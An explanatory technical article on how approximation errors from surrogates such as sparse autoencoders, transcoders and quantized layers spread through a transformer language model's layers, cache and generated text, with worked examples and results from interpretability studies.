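# How errors build up when part of a language model is replaced by an approximation

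## Language models, replacement parts and how text is generated

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers and engineers often replace one component of a finished model with an approximation, because they want a component that people can understand or one that needs less computation. The approximation is never exact, and because the model takes its own output as input, a slight error can change everything it writes afterwards.

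The original model is the unmodified language model. A surrogate is an approximation that replaces part of it, and a replacement model is the original model with one or more surrogates in place.

### From tokens to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prompt "So long and thanks for" to illustrate how a model predicts the next token. Their example model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

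Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

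h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream between that layer's attention and its MLP. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Written out over all the layers, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus every update along the way.

Attention lets one position use information from another. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It compares a position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the corresponding values. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes this as the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another. So as long as the text stays the same, an error at one position can reach another only through attention.

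The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. MLPs typically hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026).

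After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to both would leave them unchanged.

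### Choosing tokens and keeping the past

Generating text requires picking a token from the probability distribution. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. The two tokens above get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5, and 0.62 and 0.38 at temperature 2.

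Either way, the chosen token is added to the end of the text and the model runs again. After "all" is added, Jurafsky and Martin's example model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. If sampling had picked "your" instead, the model would have computed the next distribution from a different text.

Each new token's query needs the keys and values of every earlier token. These vectors never change once computed, because no position can attend to later ones, so software stores them in the KV cache. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. In the second, decode, it handles one new token at a time, adding that token's key and value to the cache in every layer and attending over all the entries. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calls the cache "write-once per token and read-forever". A small error in an entry therefore remains in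 the cache, where every later token can attend to it.

The cache can take up a lot of memory. Meta's Llama-3-70B needs 0.33 megabytes of cache per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. The older and much smaller Llama-2-13B needs more, 0.82 megabytes per token, because its query heads do not share keys and values.

### Why anyone swaps a component

MLP neurons are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues point out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise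 even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

Researchers have commonly responded by training an interpretable surrogate, which is built so that people can understand its parts. It has far more hidden units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few of these units, called features, are active on any one token. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognizable thing.

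The case against neurons is weaker than it looked a couple of years ago. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers should get as far as they can with neurons before turning to learned features, although it concedes that its own circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders (a kind of surrogate defined below) and found that in late layers roughly half of the active features were near-copies of single neurons, meaning that their input and output directions both closely matched the neuron's. Neurons' strongest activations were also about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Neurons did worse on weaker activations and much worse on narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best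 transcoder feature fired on its phrase about three quarters of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. There is still a reason to train surrogates, but it is strongest for early layers and very specific concepts.

Engineers use approximations to reduce memory traffic. Generating one token takes fairly little arithmetic, but the hardware has to fetch the weights and the whole cache from memory each time. Quantization reduces this traffic by storing numbers with fewer bits, which means rounding them to a coarser grid. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Engineers quantize weights, activations (the intermediate values the model computes) and cache entries. The damage from rounding is uneven, as is the damage from other ways of shrinking the cache. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) cites analyses in which cache compression weakened some abilities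 while overall scores held steady.

A rounded layer and a sparse surrogate are very different designs, but they raise the same problem. Given the same input, the new component's output differs from the old one's by a vector called the local error.

### Four kinds of interpretable surrogate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector from one place in the model and approximates that same vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Its training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations, which are the coefficients on those directions. The size penalty pushes most of the activations to zero. An SAE only reconstructs its input and does not imitate the computation of any layer.

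A transcoder does imitate a layer: it takes the MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the output is a sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its activation. Training minimizes

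‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the local error. The second adds up the feature activations, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, so some local error is expected. A transcoder trained with a higher λ activates fewer features and usually copies the MLP less well.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the surrogate output at layer 10 is a sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used CLTs to replace all of a model's MLPs at once and noted that reconstruction errors can compound across layers.

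Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) proposed the Mixture of Decoders (MxD) in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. An MxD leaves the hidden units dense and makes the choice of output matrix sparse. For each token, a gate selects a few "experts" out of tens of thousands, and each expert is a complete linear map from the hidden units to the output. A transcoder with 32 active features can move its output in only 32 directions, whereas a single MxD expert can keep the full range of the original MLP's output matrix. In tests on four models of up to 3 billion parameters, MxDs raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity.

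### Two ways to run a model over text

In forced decoding, also called teacher forcing, a researcher feeds a model a fixed text, such as "The cat sat on the mat", and records its prediction at each position. After "The cat sat on the", the original model might predict "mat" while the replacement model predicts "sofa". The researcher notes the disagreement, and both models then get "mat" as their next input because it is the next word in the text.

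In free-running generation, each model continues from the text it has generated so far. The replacement model's text is now "The cat sat on the sofa", so its later predictions continue a different sentence from the original model's.

Most published scores for surrogates come from forced decoding. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, measured the original model's loss on a large body of text, swapped one MLP for its transcoder, and measured the loss again on the same text. The difference in loss measures how much worse the predictions become on text somebody else wrote, but it doesn't show what the replacement model would have written. That requires a harsher test, in which both models generate text and the results are compared word for word.

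### Three measures of difference

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". At some position the original model gives them probabilities P = (0.8, 0.2) and the replacement model gives Q = (0.6, 0.4).

Cross-entropy loss measures how well one model predicts a real text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over positions. If that token was "yes", the original model's loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and the replacement model's is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. If it was "no", the losses are 1.61 and 0.92, so the replacement model has the lower loss. The average loss can therefore change only slightly even when the losses at single positions change a lot, because increases at some positions offset decreases at others.

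KL divergence leaves the real text out of the sum and compares the two distributions directly:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i))

In the example this is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It equals the replacement model's average extra loss on tokens drawn from the original model's distribution. The order of P and Q matters, since KL(Q‖P) is about 0.105 nats.

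Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities, which here is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no token has a nonzero probability under both.

None of the three is a measure of local error, and all three can disagree with it. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a surrogate for Google's Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active MLP neurons and training a linear correction on top. It reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but had a lower KL divergence from the original model. Evidently some parts of a layer's output matter much less to the prediction than others.

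Nor does a nonzero distance mean different text. With P and Q as above, greedy decoding picks "yes" from both.

### The path of an error

Suppose someone replaces the MLP in layer 10 of a 30-layer model with a surrogate and runs the modified model on "So long and thanks for". At each of the five words, the surrogate's output differs from the original MLP's by a small vector, called the local error, which is added to the residual stream.

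Attention and MLPs in layers 11 to 30 take that stream as input, so their updates differ slightly from those in the original model. These differences may enlarge the error or partly cancel it, and the error that remains after the final layer shifts the logits.

Layers 11 to 30 also compute their keys and values from the altered stream, so the entries they cache for all five words are slightly wrong. The entries in layers 1 to 10 are still exact because nothing before the surrogate has changed.

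The text has not changed yet either. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, so their logits differ by about 0.29. Under greedy decoding, the replacement model still writes "all" unless the error puts "the" or another token ahead of it. The two models can produce identical text for some time while their logits differ slightly. The first position where they pick different tokens is the first divergence.

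From that point on, the replacement model processes a different text. The new token's starting vector differs from the one the original model receives, so even layers 1 to 10 compute different values. They would still do so if the surrogate became perfect at that moment.

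## How an error at one replaced layer reaches the output

In the simplest case, a surrogate replaces one layer, the text is fixed, and the rest of the model is unchanged. Even then, the size of the surrogate's local error is a poor guide to how much the final prediction changes, because later layers can shrink or enlarge an error depending on its direction.

### From one layer to the next

Let h_ℓ be the original model's residual stream after layer ℓ, and ĥ_ℓ the replacement model's. Both include the vectors at every token position, since attention can carry an error from one position to another. The deviation is e_ℓ = ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ.

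Write f_ℓ for everything that layer ℓ adds to the stream, attention and MLP combined, and f̂_ℓ for the same layer in the replacement model. The original model computes h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)). Subtracting this from the replacement model's equation gives

e_ℓ = e_(ℓ−1) + [f̂_ℓ(ĥ_(ℓ−1)) − f̂_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))] + [f̂_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) − f_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))]

The term e_(ℓ−1) is the deviation already present at the layer's input, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The first bracket is the change in the layer's output caused by that deviation. The last bracket is new local error, which is zero in any layer without a surrogate.

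Suppose the surrogate replaces the MLP in layer 3 of a 30-layer model. The deviation is zero up to that point. After layer 3 it equals the local error, which we can call ε. From layer 4 onwards nothing new enters, and the recursion shrinks to

e_ℓ = e_(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1) + e_(ℓ−1)) − f_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

For a small deviation, the response is approximately J_ℓ e_(ℓ−1), where J_ℓ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that lists how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number. Each layer then multiplies the deviation by (I + J_ℓ), where I is the identity matrix, and the final deviation is

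e_30 ≈ (I + J_30)(I + J_29) … (I + J_4) ε

A worst-case bound needs less information. Suppose a layer's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. The deviation after that layer is then at most (1 + K) times as long as before. Xu (2026) proves the general version in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, where every layer may add an error of its own:

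‖e_L‖ ≤ Σ_ℓ ε_ℓ × (1 + K_(ℓ+1)) × … × (1 + K_L)

Here ε_ℓ is the largest local error that layer ℓ can introduce, and L is the number of layers. When only one layer is replaced, the sum has a single term. If K is 0.1 in each of the 27 later layers, the error can grow by a factor of at most 1.1²⁷, or about 13. This factor depends heavily on K. It is under 4 when K is 0.05 and about 137 when K is 0.2.

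The theorem limits how much an error can grow but doesn't show that it grows at all, so Xu goes too far in using it to explain why errors in early layers get amplified. The paper's simulations also use small synthetic matrices, so they don't provide a value of K for a real language model.

The bound can be loose. If every layer's response is a tenth as long as the incoming deviation, K is 0.1 whatever direction the response points in, but the error at the output depends on that direction. Over 27 layers, the error grows 13-fold if the response always points the same way as the deviation, grows by only 14% if it is always at right angles to the deviation, and shrinks to 6% of its original length if it always points the opposite way. The right-angle case is a natural first guess, because two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

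After the last layer, the deviation changes the logits. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. In the earlier "yes" or "no" example, the probabilities shift from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, which changes the gap between the two logits by 0.98. The estimate is therefore ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.98², or 0.077 nats, and the exact value is 0.092. The estimate grows with the square of the logit changes, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the divergence.

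### Why an error can stay small

Each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before attention and the MLP use it. Any part of the deviation that points along the stream only changes the stream's length, so the rescaling removes it. Gurnee (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the activations they replace, so Gurnee gave the original activations the reconstructions' lengths while keeping their directions. The KL divergence from the model's original output was almost zero.

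Rescaling also weakens the rest of the deviation if the stream grows. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measured the stream's length in a 40-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Between layers 10 and 38 it grew by about 8% per layer, which compounds to a factor of eight over 27 layers. Relative to the stream, a deviation that kept its length would shrink to an eighth of its original size, and one that grew 13-fold would be only 1.6 times as large.

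Errors in some directions may also have little effect on later layers. Gurnee gives a hypothetical example in which activations have 1,000 dimensions but mostly lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, and later layers barely use the other 500. About half of a random error's squared length would then lie in those other 500 dimensions and have little effect.

Finally, later layers can compensate for the error. In the recursion, a layer's response then points partly against the deviation and cancels some of it. Apollo Research's *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* proposed in 2024 that disturbing a real activation should barely change the output until the disturbance reaches a certain size. A comment under Gurnee's post suggests why a model might learn this. If features share dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, each active feature causes faint false readings on others, so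 the model needs a threshold below which it treats a reading as zero. A small error spread over all directions would stay below most of these thresholds.

The write-up *Activation plateaus*, from a 2025 research fellowship, reports a direct test on GPT-2 Large. The experimenters took pairs of texts that differed only in their last token. They blended the two early-layer activations at that token in varying proportions, ran the rest of the model on each blend, and measured how far the output had moved from the first text's output towards the second's. As the blend changed, the output moved at a fairly steady rate for some pairs, but for others it barely moved, then jumped, then barely moved again.

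The plateaus became flatter with each layer the blend passed through. MLPs were responsible, because holding all their outputs constant removed the plateaus, whereas holding attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of GPT-2 Large without the usual normalization had nearly identical plateaus, so this damping is not just a side effect of rescaling.

An error can grow quickly at the boundary between two plateaus. The MLPs' Jacobians were much larger there, so a small change in input produced a large change in output. The same surrogate error could therefore fade on one text and grow on another whose activation lies near a boundary.

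It is less clear how large an error can be before it pushes an activation out of a flat region. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that these regions appear to be much larger than the regions within which a network's MLPs act as one linear function. An error could then switch some neurons on or off while the activation stays in the same flat region. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such flat regions around artificial activations built from SAE features. If the outputs of real surrogates also lack them, further errors may affect the model's output more, which would matter most when several layers have surrogates.

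### Shallow and deep layers

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how the response to an error changes with depth. They borrowed the Lyapunov exponent, which describes how quickly two nearly identical states of a system move apart over time, and treated each layer as a time step. They changed one number in one token's vector by a small amount δ at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, and recorded the resulting change Δ in every number that the next layer put out. For each of these numbers they calculated

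λ = ln(|Δ|/|δ|)

A value of 0.69 means the change is twice as large as the original nudge, and −0.69 means it is half as large. Most values were negative in shallow layers, while many were positive in deep layers. Li and colleagues concluded that shallow layers damp disturbances and deep layers amplify them.

This agrees only partly with the results for GPT-2 Large, where later layers still flattened the response, but less than earlier ones did. The evidence for amplification is also limited. The published maps cover one model and one example text, "Cats are animals", and they describe individual vector entries rather than the length of the whole deviation. In the Qwen model, whose vectors have 5,120 entries, if a nudge to one entry changed every entry in the next layer by a tenth of the nudge, all the exponents would be negative, but the deviation would be about seven times as long as the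 nudge.

Li and colleagues go further and call language models chaotic systems. Their exponents don't establish this, because chaos is a property of systems that run indefinitely, and an error passes through each of the model's 40 layers only once per token. They also report that setting the smallest 5% of activations to zero cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. They did this in every layer, so the result doesn't show how an error in a single layer spreads.

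### Surrogate errors and random errors

Engineers and theorists often model an approximation error as random noise. For SAEs, this turns out to be too optimistic.

Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens and replaced the residual stream at one layer with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction produced between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point did, depending on the layer. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few extreme tokens. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

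SAE errors might do more damage than random errors because they are similar at neighbouring tokens and add up, while random errors are independent and partly cancel. Gurnee tested this by replacing the activation at only one token. Total divergence fell, but the SAE reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random point at that token. The same was true at the next token in nearly every layer.

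The effect varies widely around this average. For each token tested, Gurnee compared the effect of the SAE's error with the effects of 500 random errors of the same length. Many SAE errors did about as much damage as a typical random error, and many others did far more. No obvious type of token accounted for the difference, but tokens with especially damaging SAE errors at one layer tended to have them at other layers too.

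Gurnee notes a weakness in the post's favoured comparison, which uses a random error drawn equally from all directions. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a random error consists mostly of changes that would never occur in practice. Later layers may make little use of the directions in which activations hardly vary.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) followed this up in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated random activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. These errors changed the predictions much more than errors drawn equally from all directions, and generally about as much as SAE errors of the same length. The effects of these errors and SAE errors were nearly identical at layer 6, but a gap sometimes remained at other layers, so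 later summaries that say the gap disappeared are a little too strong.

Given the follow-up, the SAE errors in Gurnee's result no longer look pathological, because they do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same length. But they still do several times more damage than uniform noise, so anyone who estimates the effect of a surrogate by adding such noise will underestimate it.

Lee and Heimersheim's data also include a case where a longer error does less damage. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than the activation they replace, and one variant is also trained to preserve the activations in later layers. They generally reconstruct the activation less accurately than ordinary SAEs, yet they cause less KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched these SAEs' errors along their original directions, the divergence stayed low until the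 error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two unrelated activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Training had evidently pushed the errors into directions to which later layers respond weakly unless the error is large.

How much an error matters also depends on where in the text it occurs. Xu simulated two ways of rounding a layer's weights to four bits. GPTQ, a standard method, minimizes the average output error over all tokens. Xu's variant gives more weight to tokens where the output matters more to the loss. Its average output error was four times larger than GPTQ's, but its estimated loss increase was less than a third as large. The variant was bound to do well on this estimate because it directly minimizes the formula that produced it, but the simulation does show how much the two goals can differ.

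### The "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders

If SAE errors are not random, some of their structure should be predictable. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigates this in public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. "Dark matter" is the paper's term for what an SAE leaves out of its reconstruction.

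The best-fitting linear map from the original activation to the SAE's error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance on held-out activations, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear formula explained between 70% and 95% of its variance. So the activation alone is enough to predict, to a large extent, how badly an SAE will reconstruct it.

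Larger SAEs failed in much the same places as smaller ones. For a fixed number of active features, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as SAEs grew, but in the middle layers the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance left unexplained at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The curve falls from about 31% for an SAE with 16,000 features to 22% for one with a million, and levels off at 18.6%.

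When Engels and colleagues inserted the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error into the model separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. The researchers suspect that the predictable part contains ordinary features that a larger SAE would eventually learn, and that the unpredictable part contains fewer of them.

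Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* why the common summary of this work, that half of SAE error is linear, is too simple. The figures of 15% to 72% are averages over the individual numbers in the error vector. Each number counts equally, however much it varies, so the averages may differ from the share of the total error that is predictable. Predictable error isn't necessarily interpretable, since a linear map can predict a vector without revealing any meaningful features in it. The 18.6% floor is also an extrapolation beyond any SAE that the researchers tested.

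The finding suggests that adding a linear path alongside the sparse features is a simple way to improve a surrogate. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) added one to a transcoder and found that it improved the approximation without lowering the features' interpretability scores. However, anyone trying to understand the layer then has to account for a dense matrix as well as the features.

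### What one swap costs

The most direct measure of damage is splice cost, the increase in next-token loss when a surrogate's output replaces the original activation. Delisle and Tan (2026) measured it for nine models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In each model, they placed one SAE with 64 active features per token on the residual stream after a middle layer.

They also showed why the usual accuracy score can't replace this test. In the middle layers of these models, between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction, because a few tokens have very large values along it. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so their overall scores are very high. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance in the remaining directions unexplained. The last column below gives the second percentage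 for each model.

| Model | Original loss (nats) | Loss added by the SAE (nats) | Variance unexplained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 14% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 11% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 33% |
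| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 22% |

An extra 0.08 nats of loss means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) falls by about 8%, and an extra 0.238 nats means it falls by about 21%. The added loss doesn't track model size or reconstruction error. Pythia-70M's SAE left the least variance unexplained outside the main direction but added the second-most loss, while Qwen's left the most variance unexplained and added a middling amount of loss.

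Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before applying the SAE and restored it exactly afterwards, so the SAE could use its 64 features for everything else. The degradation caused by the SAE fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by around 10% in the two largest Pythia models, but by less than 1% in Pythia-70M.

These figures probably overstate how much a good SAE would degrade the model's output. Delisle and Tan trained each SAE on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, whereas Shi and colleagues list two protocols that use 500 million. The SAEs were also narrow, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

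Losses in nats are hard to picture, so Paulo and Belrose compared the damage with lost training. They replaced the MLP in the sixth of Pythia-160M's 12 layers with a transcoder trained on 8 billion tokens, which had 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. The model's loss rose to its level after 25% of the training data. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer raised the loss further, to roughly its level after 10%. This is consistent with the SAE having to reconstruct the sum of everything the model has added to the stream so far, while the transcoder approximates only one layer's contribution.

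Deleting the MLP's output gave a loss similar to that of a checkpoint 10% to 15% of the way through training. By this measure, the transcoder recovered only part of what the layer contributes, even though it had a linear path.

Comparing the modified model to an earlier checkpoint makes the damage look large, because models learn quickly at first and slowly later, so a modest rise in loss can correspond to a large share of the training data. In Delisle and Tan's test, an SAE in the same model raised the loss by only 4%. Paulo and Belrose also warn that the checkpoints' losses on their test prompts did not fall steadily during training, so the percentages of training data are rough. Even with the same average loss, the modified model may do better than the early checkpoint on some tasks and worse on others.

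Paulo and Belrose's main aim was to replace the transcoder's features with plain-English descriptions. They tried this on only one layer because they expected that rewriting every MLP at once would make the model unusable.

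## What happens when many layers are replaced together

When a model contains only one surrogate, that surrogate receives exactly the input that the original component would have received, because nothing before it has changed. In a model with several surrogates, the later ones receive inputs that the earlier ones have altered. Surrogates are normally trained only on activations from the unmodified model, so a later surrogate may imitate its layer well on those activations and still do badly on the altered inputs.

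Suppose surrogates replace the MLPs in layers 3 and 8. The layer 3 surrogate's error alters the input to layer 8, so even the original MLP in layer 8 would have produced a different output. The layer 8 surrogate adds its own error, which may be much larger than on a clean input because the altered input may be unlike anything in its training data.

Replacing many MLPs also removes a safeguard against small deviations. In GPT-2 Large, as described earlier, the MLPs were mainly responsible for damping them, and surrogates won't necessarily do so in the same way.

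### Clean inputs and propagating errors

Researchers use two tests to find out how much of the damage comes from altered inputs.

In a clean-input test, researchers run the original model over a text and store its activations. They then run the model again with all the surrogates in place, but give each surrogate the stored activation instead of the one that arrives from the layer below. In an error-propagating test, each surrogate receives the activation computed by the altered model's earlier layers. Only the error-propagating test measures how the altered model performs without the original running beside it.

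Both tests use a fixed text, so both are forms of forced decoding. Some researchers call the clean-input test "teacher-forced", but others use that term for any run over a fixed text.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add a single-layer test, which replaces only one layer at a time. They point out that a perfectly faithful reconstruction would score about the same on all three tests, so a gap between the clean-input and error-propagating scores is a warning sign. The size of the gap shows how much harm the replacements do by passing altered activations to one another.

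The contents of the gap depend on the kind of surrogate. A transcoder adds its output to the residual stream, so in a clean-input test the local errors of all the transcoders still add up in the stream and reach the attention layers. The test only keeps these errors out of the transcoders' inputs. An SAE on the residual stream replaces the whole stream, so in a clean-input test the last SAE overwrites the effects of all earlier SAEs, and the gap contains all of those effects.

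### Several sparse autoencoders at once

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Pythia-1.4B with SAEs on the residual stream at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on 500 million tokens each, in versions with 40, 80, 160 and 320 active features per token.

They suspected that ordinary SAEs waste much of their capacity. The residual stream carries most of its content forward, so a linear formula can predict a large part of the activation at layer 6 from the activation at layer 0. An ordinary SAE at layer 6 has to learn all of that content again. A residualized SAE, or ReSAE, learns only what the formula misses:

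r₆ = h₆ − (A h₀ + c)

Here h₀ and h₆ are the activations at layers 0 and 6, and A and c are a matrix and an offset that the researchers fitted beforehand on 500,000 tokens. To rebuild the full activation at layer 6, they apply the formula to the reconstruction from layer 0 and add the ReSAE's reconstruction of r₆. They rebuild layers 12 and 18 the same way, each from the selected layer before it.

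This design also helps when errors from an earlier layer alter the ReSAE's input. In an error-propagating run, the formula uses the reconstruction from layer 0, including its errors. If those errors reach layer 6 in the way the formula predicts, the subtraction removes them from the ReSAE's input, which then looks more like its training data. The errors remain in the residual stream, because the rebuilt activation includes the formula's prediction.

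In the clean-input test on Pythia, ReSAEs had the lowest loss at every sparsity level, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs. They explained 78% to 86% of the variance, depending on the number of active features, while ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90%. With 320 active features, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the original model. This increase of 0.138 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 13%.

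Part of this advantage may come from using more active features. With four ordinary SAEs, the clean-input loss depends only on the last one, at layer 18, because its output overwrites the residual stream. That SAE has 320 active features. The ReSAE reconstruction at layer 18 combines contributions from all four layers, so it can use four times as many active features.

In the harder test, where errors propagate, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or 320 active features but worse with very few. Poduval and colleagues suggest that a ReSAE with too few features misses information that the linear formula can't recover later.

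The effect of propagation is much clearer in the results for Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model. These tests used four to seven SAEs at regular intervals from layer 2 to layer 26, each with 160 active features. ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.026 to 0.058 nats with clean inputs, but by 0.743 to 1.093 nats when errors could propagate, at least 12 times as much. The clean-input test alone would have made them look almost harmless. Ordinary SAEs added 1.591 to 2.371 nats when errors could propagate, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 80% to 91%.

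On Pythia, a classifier that could use only a few features usually did better with ReSAE features than with ordinary SAE features, but ordinary SAEs were usually better for deleting a misleading cue without damaging other information.

### Why the joint damage can be less than the sum

Poduval and colleagues also checked whether single-layer tests could predict the joint damage. Let CE(S) be the model's loss in an error-propagating run with SAEs at the set of layers S, and CE(∅) the loss of the original model. The damage is

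Δ_S = CE(S) − CE(∅)

and the "overinteraction" is the joint damage minus the sum of the single-layer damages:

OI(S) = Δ_S − Σ_(ℓ∈S) Δ_{ℓ}

Suppose each of four SAEs raises the loss by 0.5 nats on its own, and all four together raise it by 1.4. The overinteraction is 1.4 − (4 × 0.5), or −0.6 nats. Zero would mean that the separate increases add up exactly, and a positive value would mean that the joint increase is larger than their sum.

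For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, the value was strongly negative, especially with few active features. One would expect a positive value if errors compounded.

One likely reason is that the SAEs lose some of the same information. If the SAE at layer 0 drops a detail, the SAE at layer 6 can't drop it again, so that loss appears twice across the single-layer tests but only once in the joint test. This overlap is plausible because Poduval and colleagues found that much of each layer's activation is predictable from earlier layers.

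Loss also tends to level off as damage accumulates, because predictions that are little better than guesses based on word frequency can't become much less informative. A single SAE with only 40 active features probably does a lot of damage already, which leaves less room for loss to rise when four are used together. A later SAE might also remove part of an earlier error, if none of its features match that error's direction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

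Errors can still build up when overinteraction is negative. In the invented example, the four SAEs together do almost three times as much damage as any one of them. Surrogates can also be poor when overinteraction is near zero. With 80 active features, the joint damage from ReSAEs was nearly additive, which made it easier to predict, but it was no smaller than the damage from ordinary SAEs. ReSAEs did better on loss only at 160 active features.

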